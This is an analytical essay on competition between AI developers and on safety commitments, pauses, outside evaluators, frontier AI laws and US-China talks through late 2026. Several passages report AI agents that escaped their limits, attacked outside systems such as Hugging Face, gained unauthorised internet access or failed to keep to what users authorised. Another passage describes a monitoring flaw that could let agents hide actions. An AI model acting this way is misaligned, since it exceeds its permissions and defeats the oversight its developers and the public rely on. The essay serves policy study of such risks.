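Experience may not correct the mistake in time. A developer that considers a hazard of 25% a year and one of 5% equally likely should, after three years without a catastrophe, put the chance of the higher figure at only 35%. The evidence supports this update, but it makes the developer more willing to race even if the technology has become more dangerous in the meantime. A catastrophe that ruined the industry would reveal the danger too late for developers to slow down.

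Developers might learn more from a smaller disaster. Tan expects such a warning to fail because it would not change the prize for winning. That follows from his assumption that a rival will race whatever happens. If competitors can respond to one another, a visible accident could help by raising each one's estimate of the danger and showing each that the others had seen the same evidence. It would help less if every developer blamed the accident on another company's carelessness and concluded that its own system was safe.

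Present estimates of the danger may be too low to produce much restraint. At the top of the range that Gan cites, the median AI researcher's estimate is 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is only about 1% a year, well below the 5% at which the two firms in the example would prefer to pace. The comparison is rough, because the survey questions weren't about the danger of racing at full speed, and the 5% depends on invented growth rates. But it suggests that a developer could accept the median researcher's view and still prefer to race.

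Governments and developers may also disagree about the danger, as Trump and Amodei did in September 2026. A government that dismisses the danger has no reason of its own to slow its companies down, and it can hardly persuade another government that it would keep an agreement based on that danger.

Rendall and colleagues warn that even officials who believe in the danger may prefer risking it to being defeated. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that fall behind still earn something, so they always have something to lose in a catastrophe. But an official who regards defeat as no better than catastrophe gains nothing by holding back unless the rival does too.

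## What developers did with their safety commitments as models grew stronger

OpenAI and Anthropic have left the fullest public record of how developers treat their safety commitments as models improve. In 2025 and 2026, both companies abandoned or weakened some commitments, which is consistent with the idea that growing rewards put pressure on them. They also accepted some additional delay and supervision, as would be expected if growing danger encourages restraint.

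OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are published policies that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Neither company had to adopt one, so the revisions show fairly directly what each was willing to promise.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework and included a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

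The third condition restrains OpenAI least when a rival already offers dangerous help to anyone who asks, because weaker safeguards at OpenAI would then add little to the overall risk. OpenAI would also be most tempted to follow the rival in that situation.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a separate change that made testing whether a model could spread disinformation voluntary. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, a retreat that would not be visible in a policy's wording.

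Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic gave competition as a reason for narrowing its safety pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One executive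 told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

These statements are the most direct evidence that competition over general systems strains safety commitments. They aren't conclusive, because a company that drops a rule it found impractical may prefer to blame its rivals. A board member described the old rule as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which complains about rigidity as much as competition. But Anthropic had little reason to invent this explanation, since it amounts to admitting that the company was unwilling to accept the consequences of pausing alone.

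Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As in the Armstrong model, the leader's caution would depend on the size of its lead. Leads last about seven weeks, so this condition could often excuse Anthropic from pausing.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that developers' safety promises were worthless. Anthropic has also revised the policy more often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 29 months before February 2026 and five between then and July. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but it also makes each version a weaker promise.

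### Restricted models and interrupted training

In the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it began restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very critical of Anthropic, quotes the remark.

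OpenAI made a similar choice in September when it limited GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions. *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

These restrictions show that developers sometimes act on danger, but both concern a single capability, which would be just as worrying in a narrow program. Astra's breadth may even have reduced the revenue OpenAI lost by restricting it. The maker of a narrow hacking tool would have to withhold its whole product, whereas OpenAI could withhold one function and still sell Astra for office work and programming. Withholding one function works only if the company's filters can reliably separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

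During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training repeatedly escaped their intended limits and reached or attacked outside computer systems. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th, according to *Path to Astra*. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic halted cyber evaluations run with outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

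OpenAI stopped again in September. A research model had taken advantage of a faulty setting to get some access to the internet, and the company responded by pausing training of all its strongest models. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

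### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September, between these two pauses, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

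Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the AI systems of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from today's systems, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the formal models, a stronger system makes delay more attractive by raising the danger. Amodei's argument adds another reason for restraint, which is that a stronger system makes each month of safety research more productive.

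His plan had three steps, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which he said would need government support because some kinds of coordination raise legal problems. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic's commitment was therefore mainly a way to check on its own conduct, while any general slowdown depended on other developers and governments.

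Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also backed Amodei but expected research to continue at the same speed and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would do much less to slow a race, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with the call to slow down.

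The developers who replied gave up as little by endorsing a joint slowdown as Hassabis and Amodei had in January. They would likely have given the same replies whether they preferred joint pacing to racing or were confident that no agreement would follow.

### What the measures cost

The table lists the main decisions in order. The costs shown are mostly reported by the developers or inferred from the nature of the measure, since nobody outside the companies has measured them.

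| Date | Measure | What prompted it | Cost to the developer | Duration | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system | Possible releases by rivals | Criticism | Open-ended | Anthropic's 2026 policy also includes commitments related to competitors |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competition, weak regulation | Criticism | Open-ended | OpenAI had already loosened its policy |
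| February 2026 | Anthropic holds back Mythos | Hacking ability | Much of a lead of several months | About four months | OpenAI later restricted Astra |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause part of their training | Agents' unauthorised actions | Training and testing time | From two to several weeks | Both paused |
| September 2026 | OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber functions | Hacking ability | Sales of those functions | Open-ended | Anthropic had restricted Mythos |
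| September 2026 | Anthropic promises access for evaluators | Faster AI research, agents' unauthorised actions | Staff time, risk of leaks | Access began in October | OpenAI made the same promise |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A model's access to the internet | Training time | 11 days | No matching pause known |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay within limits | An October release | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 20 November | Google released several models |
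| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | Security and alignment | At least six weeks | Until January or later | Too early to tell |
| November 2026 | Anthropic starts a waiting period before new models can help build better ones | AI that speeds up AI research | Two weeks per model | Experimental | Too early to tell |

A lead typically lasts seven weeks. OpenAI's 11-day pause took up less than a quarter of that time, and Anthropic's six-week delay would take up most of it. The hold on Mythos lasted more than twice as long, but Anthropic believed it had an unusually large lead.

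The comparison exaggerates the harm from the training delays. A company that postpones a new model can keep improving its existing ones and give its engineers other useful work. OpenAI also used the September pause to fix faults that might have done it more harm later.

The companies that loosened the two policies suffered no commercial loss from doing so. The changes affected how they would handle future conflicts between safety and speed, but didn't release any particular model from a safeguard. The tighter measures mostly concerned a specific model or fault, and the companies that imposed them could lift them when they chose. Over these two years, developers became less willing to bind themselves in advance and more willing to delay or restrict a product when they saw a concrete danger.

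### Which pauses ended and which pledges survived

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had blocked the models' access to the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. The pause therefore improved security, although OpenAI alone decided when the improvement was sufficient.

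Outside reviewers had also found serious weaknesses. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, described a pilot review of OpenAI from earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but they had not verified this.

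Anthropic carried out most of its promise on outside evaluators in October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

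Before this agreement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, has much narrower access than METR and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

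thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised both companies for admitting evaluators but judged that the pledge had not entirely survived contact with reality. Competition is part of the reason. The information that would best show whether a developer is being careful can also help its rivals, so even a company that wants inspection has a motive to limit it.

### Progress during the slowdown debate

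METR began a separate study of Anthropic in August, before Amodei made his pledge. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and includes unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to help from AI.

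This evidence weakens the case for steady progress, which is based on Epoch's index of public models. Human researchers still direct the work, so the study doesn't show that the research loop already sustains itself. But METR saw no sign of a bottleneck large enough to prevent further progress.

Anthropic was therefore moving about twice as fast as a year earlier when its head asked the industry to slow down, partly because of that acceleration. The company's concessions look small compared with the speedup. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace but stops completely for six weeks, the average over that year is still almost 1.7 times the old pace.

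METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, which makes the findings hard to check. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

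### Outside judgements of Anthropic's thresholds

METR's second report examined how Anthropic had applied its own policy, which includes an early warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In that report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that by her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had apparently crossed it.

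The disagreement exposes a weakness in policies based on thresholds. A developer can keep every promise that takes effect at a threshold and still delay its safeguards by judging that it hasn't reached the threshold yet, and it has a commercial reason to do so. In this case, honest uncertainty is an equally plausible explanation, because the measurements are new and METR's own staff disagreed about some of them. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

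METR can see more of what developers do than most critics can. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. Its reports assess particular claims by companies that give it access, so they don't rank the industry and can't show whether Anthropic is more or less careful than developers that give no outside evaluator access.

### The November measures

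On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

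The company used the time to move staff to security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original schedule. But the prospectus that the company filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

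Anthropic's other new rule sets a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The difference between a 14-day and a 60-day wait matters more because Anthropic trains new models so often. METR learned of three that finished training between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, a 14-day wait would keep a new model out of capability research for about a third of the time before its successor arrived. A 60-day wait would outlast that interval, so researchers would always be working with a model that Anthropic had already surpassed.

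Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day waits almost worthless. If six more generations of models came between the start of full self-improvement and dangerously capable AI, an assumption he considers generous, the waits would add 84 days in total. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near a cliff, but now thinks slowing to 85 km/h is a more accurate comparison.

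The new measures are still firmer than earlier ones in one respect. Tech Trenches describes a June pledge under which Anthropic would slow down only if every rival did the same, whereas the November delay does not depend on what rivals do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but unlike the 2023 pledge, this promise includes no test that would require the company to act.

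Developers kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 20 November, so the decision to shelve its predecessor left a gap of at most about seven weeks. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), although Hassabis had supported the call to slow down. These releases show that a developer that held back could expect its rivals to keep selling. They don't prove that any company broke a promise, since Amodei had never proposed to stop releasing models.

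### What employees have said and done

Employees see more than the public does and can make it harder to cut corners. Some have called for a slower pace in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's September essay links to. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing such a statement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, so he gave up money by leaving.

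A resignation of this kind is good evidence that the person believes the danger is serious, but weaker evidence about the danger itself. It also doesn't show how many colleagues looked at the same information and stayed. The people who disagree most strongly with a company are the most likely to leave, and their departure may make it less cautious.

Amodei thinks competition for staff also improves safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says rivals almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. If he is right, general AI offers developers larger rewards but also puts pressure on them to be safer, because a few developers are competing for the same scarce researchers. But Anthropic benefits from this account, and thezvi suspects some candidates mention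 safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

### Capability, accidents, investors or the law

The incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. Both pauses came after the company's agents had acted outside their limits, and training resumed after it had strengthened its defences. If capability alone had been the cause, a pause would more likely have begun when a model passed some threshold and lasted until researchers understood the model. The hold on Mythos fits that pattern better, since it began months before the summer incidents.

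Anthropic's share listing is another possible explanation for what the company did in the autumn. It was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay, and they began trading on 19 November, 11 days before his second. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A common speed limit would help a leader keep its position. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the second essay, though funds also had to buy them that day because the company was joining a major stock index.

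The listing can't explain the hold on Mythos in February, or OpenAI's pauses. It could also have discouraged restraint at Anthropic, because investors might have preferred a company that promised to train its next model on time. More likely, it affected how and when Anthropic publicised its restraint, and encouraged the company to have new products ready.

Fear of regulation is a weaker explanation. Anthropic asked for binding rules and opposed a federal law that would stop states from going further, while the president was rejecting a slowdown. Developers may still have hoped to shape laws they expected later. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes AI videos, objected that incumbents would get to write the rules for frontier developers and shut out newcomers. OpenAI also says its Preparedness Framework includes safety practices that Californian and European rules don't require,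 and it publishes a separate document to show how it meets those rules.

Competition explains the loosened policies better than the other explanations do. Both revisions refer to what rivals might do, and Anthropic's also refers to what they were already doing. Neither company loosened its policy because it had concluded that its models were safer than expected. But competition did not prevent the delays of 2026, including one that Anthropic says erased much of its lead.

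Ten decisions by two companies are too few to measure how strongly capability affects safety commitments. The decisions are not independent, because both companies responded to some of the same events and to each other. Capability, revenue, public attention and the number of incidents rose together, so no comparison over time can isolate the effect of any one of them. No narrow AI developer of similar size had the same laws and investors during these years, so we can't tell from the record what these companies would have done with less general systems.

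The cases show that developers can restrain themselves unilaterally despite competition. Anthropic held back Mythos for months, and OpenAI stopped training its best models without waiting for rivals. But understanding the danger isn't enough to make a developer keep its promises. Anthropic understood the case for its pledge to pause as well as anyone, and still dropped it as its models became more dangerous.

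## Whether stronger systems bring stronger government oversight

The pauses and waiting periods of 2026 lasted only as long as the developers wanted them to. A government, unlike a company, can bind every competitor in its territory at once and punish those who cheat. If stronger systems reliably led to stricter oversight, AGI would raise the penalty for skimping on safety as well as the reward.

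### Two predictions about governments

Seeing what a powerful system does can create the political will to supervise it. In June 2026, after AI models had become good at finding flaws in software, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to those cybersecurity risks. The most advanced models are also expensive to build, so regulators have only a few large companies to watch, whereas thousands of firms sell narrow AI. A government worried about spies or AI-enabled attacks also has its own reasons to find out what the large companies are building.

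The same facts also support the opposite prediction, that stronger systems bring weaker oversight. If only a few companies can build the best systems, a government may come to depend on them for its army, its economy and its lead over rivals, and treat them as national assets. The White House's 2025 strategy, America's AI Action Plan, aimed to win what it called the AI race. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* predicted that the administration would use its available tools to keep government from slowing innovation. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that wants control for its own security may also demand fewer limits, as the Pentagon did in its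 dispute with Anthropic.

Both predictions could be right about different kinds of rules. Rules that protect models from theft or misuse help a country keep its lead, but rules that slow development reduce it. A government that values its developers might therefore accept the first kind and reject the second.

### What the laws require

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on the most capable general models. The table shows what triggers each law's main duties. An operation is one step of arithmetic during training, so the number of operations measures how much computing power the training used.

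| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500m | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | $1m per violation |
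| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1m, then $3m |

The EU's rules come closest to tying oversight to capability. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can contest its classification as a systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the category covers the most advanced models at any given time, and the risks include help with biological weapons and loss of control over the model.

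California's SB 53 bases developers' obligations on computing power and revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report with each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also write a safety framework. The law leaves each company to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do about them, and the state can fine a company for breaking its own rules.

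SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary promises legally binding, but the developer can still change them. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and comply with the law by explaining why.

The original text of New York's RAISE Act was stricter. It prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it also allowed fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, cut the fines by 90% and appears to have dropped the prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New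 York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California now require identical frameworks and model reports. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules.

Illinois went further than both in July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and gives them unredacted documents. Audits begin in 2028. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement to build or run a frontier model in Illinois. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and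 contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### Whether duties grow with capability

Under these laws, general systems are subject to requirements that narrow ones aren't, which fits the hopeful argument. SB 53, for example, covers only models that are trained on broad data, designed "for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. It would not cover a program that could only design proteins, however much computing power that program used.

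Above the threshold, however, the American duties stay almost the same. A developer must produce the same documents for a model trained with twice the threshold amount of computing power as for one trained with a thousand times as much. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks can require more of a developer as a model becomes more dangerous, depending on how strictly the Commission applies it.

A fixed computing threshold also covers less over time. If training efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027 and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2028. A newcomer could then build an equally capable model without falling under any of the state laws, although the model would stay above the EU's threshold until 2030. Anticipating this problem, California's legislature warned that models behind the frontier may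 one day pose catastrophic risks too, and told a state agency to recommend better definitions every year.

The revenue trigger leaves another gap. A company funded by investors, with almost no sales, could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a safety framework in California.

None of the four laws sets a maximum rate of progress, a waiting period before release or a ceiling on training. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious systemic risk, which could stop a release but would not slow the research behind it. In California, developers may publish the required report on the day they release the model, so the reporting requirement does not delay the release. SB 53 gives no official the power to take a model off the market. California could suspend Cruise's permit, so it can still stop a narrow system more easily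 than a general one.

The American fines are also too small to offset a large gain. In the earlier example of a company that could skip a round of testing, a $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be imposed, would reduce the largest net gain, $3 billion, by 0.03%. The EU's fine grows with the company's revenue and could reach $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, which is large but still only a fifth of the gain.

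California's disclosure rules may do more for oversight than its fines. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, which gives officials some view of systems the public can't see. But these summaries are confidential, so they can't reassure rivals that a developer is holding back.

SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. An AI agent's break-in to another company's computers may not count if nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, unless the agent also deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. It is therefore unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

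SB 53's treatment of the federal government fits the national-asset argument better. The law excludes the government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. IAPP reports that the White House has also tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. New York and Illinois passed AI laws anyway, which shows that one government can protect developers while another in the same country regulates them.

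### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and executives from Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each company promised four layers of control:

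- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with any problems.

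The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors would judge whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as planned.

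The signatories did not agree to delay a model, wait between models or stop training if a test went badly. The Accord therefore lacks the limit on pace that makes Gan's common rule effective. It could still reduce accidents if the audits found faults that the companies would otherwise miss.

The Accord followed reports that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Visible danger had therefore led even a president who opposed regulation to act, though the result was only a promise. Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to outside evaluators two weeks earlier, so the third layer mostly repeated their commitments, but it was new for companies that had made none.

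Officials met the Accord's signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the new deadlines the White House announced. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum internal standards, and would "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. As of early December, the companies had agreed mostly on a timetable. The last deadline is four months after the signing, long enough for Anthropic to finish training about three new models at its recent rate.

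A promise of this kind also depends on the people who made it. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, had resigned as its chief executive by the time Trump met Xi on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The Accord suggests that turning these steps into law may make sense. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), and Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. One member's demand is weak evidence of what a majority would pass. Trump could also veto a bill. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he told an Asia-Pacific summit in November that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. A federal task force,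 the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

No American or European law binds a Chinese developer, so a rule covering every leading competitor would need an agreement with China. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, prepared one in talks before Trump and Xi met at the White House in September. The two governments then agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents and to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

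Bessent described its purpose in a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command, and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He did not propose that either country slow down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. Neither government put this in a written statement. The reported agreement goes further than Xi and President Joe Biden's November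 2024 affirmation that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But without a text, nobody can tell what counts as a major operation, or whether an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved.

Neither government is known to have held a separate session of technical experts by early December. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

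The United States was also trying to slow China down. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A larger American lead could leave more room for precautions. But if China's government believes the United States is using every means to hold it back, it has less reason to trust American promises.

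### What happened with nuclear weapons

The history of nuclear weapons is the usual example of governments learning to control a dangerous technology. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Within 13 months, Congress passed a law that put American nuclear materials and weapons work under a new government agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The law was meant to keep the bomb out of other hands and did not limit the American arsenal, which grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949.

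The first attempt at international control of nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. Each side's plan would have left the other exposed in the meantime. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December, and the Soviet Union could block its adoption with a veto in the Security Council. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

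The first treaty to restrict nuclear testing came 18 years after the first nuclear explosion. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific turned out more than twice as powerful as planned and dropped fallout on islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. The test caused worldwide alarm, and negotiations on a test ban opened in Geneva in 1958. They stalled over inspections, because the Soviet Union suspected spying and the United States feared cheating. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Ten months later they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

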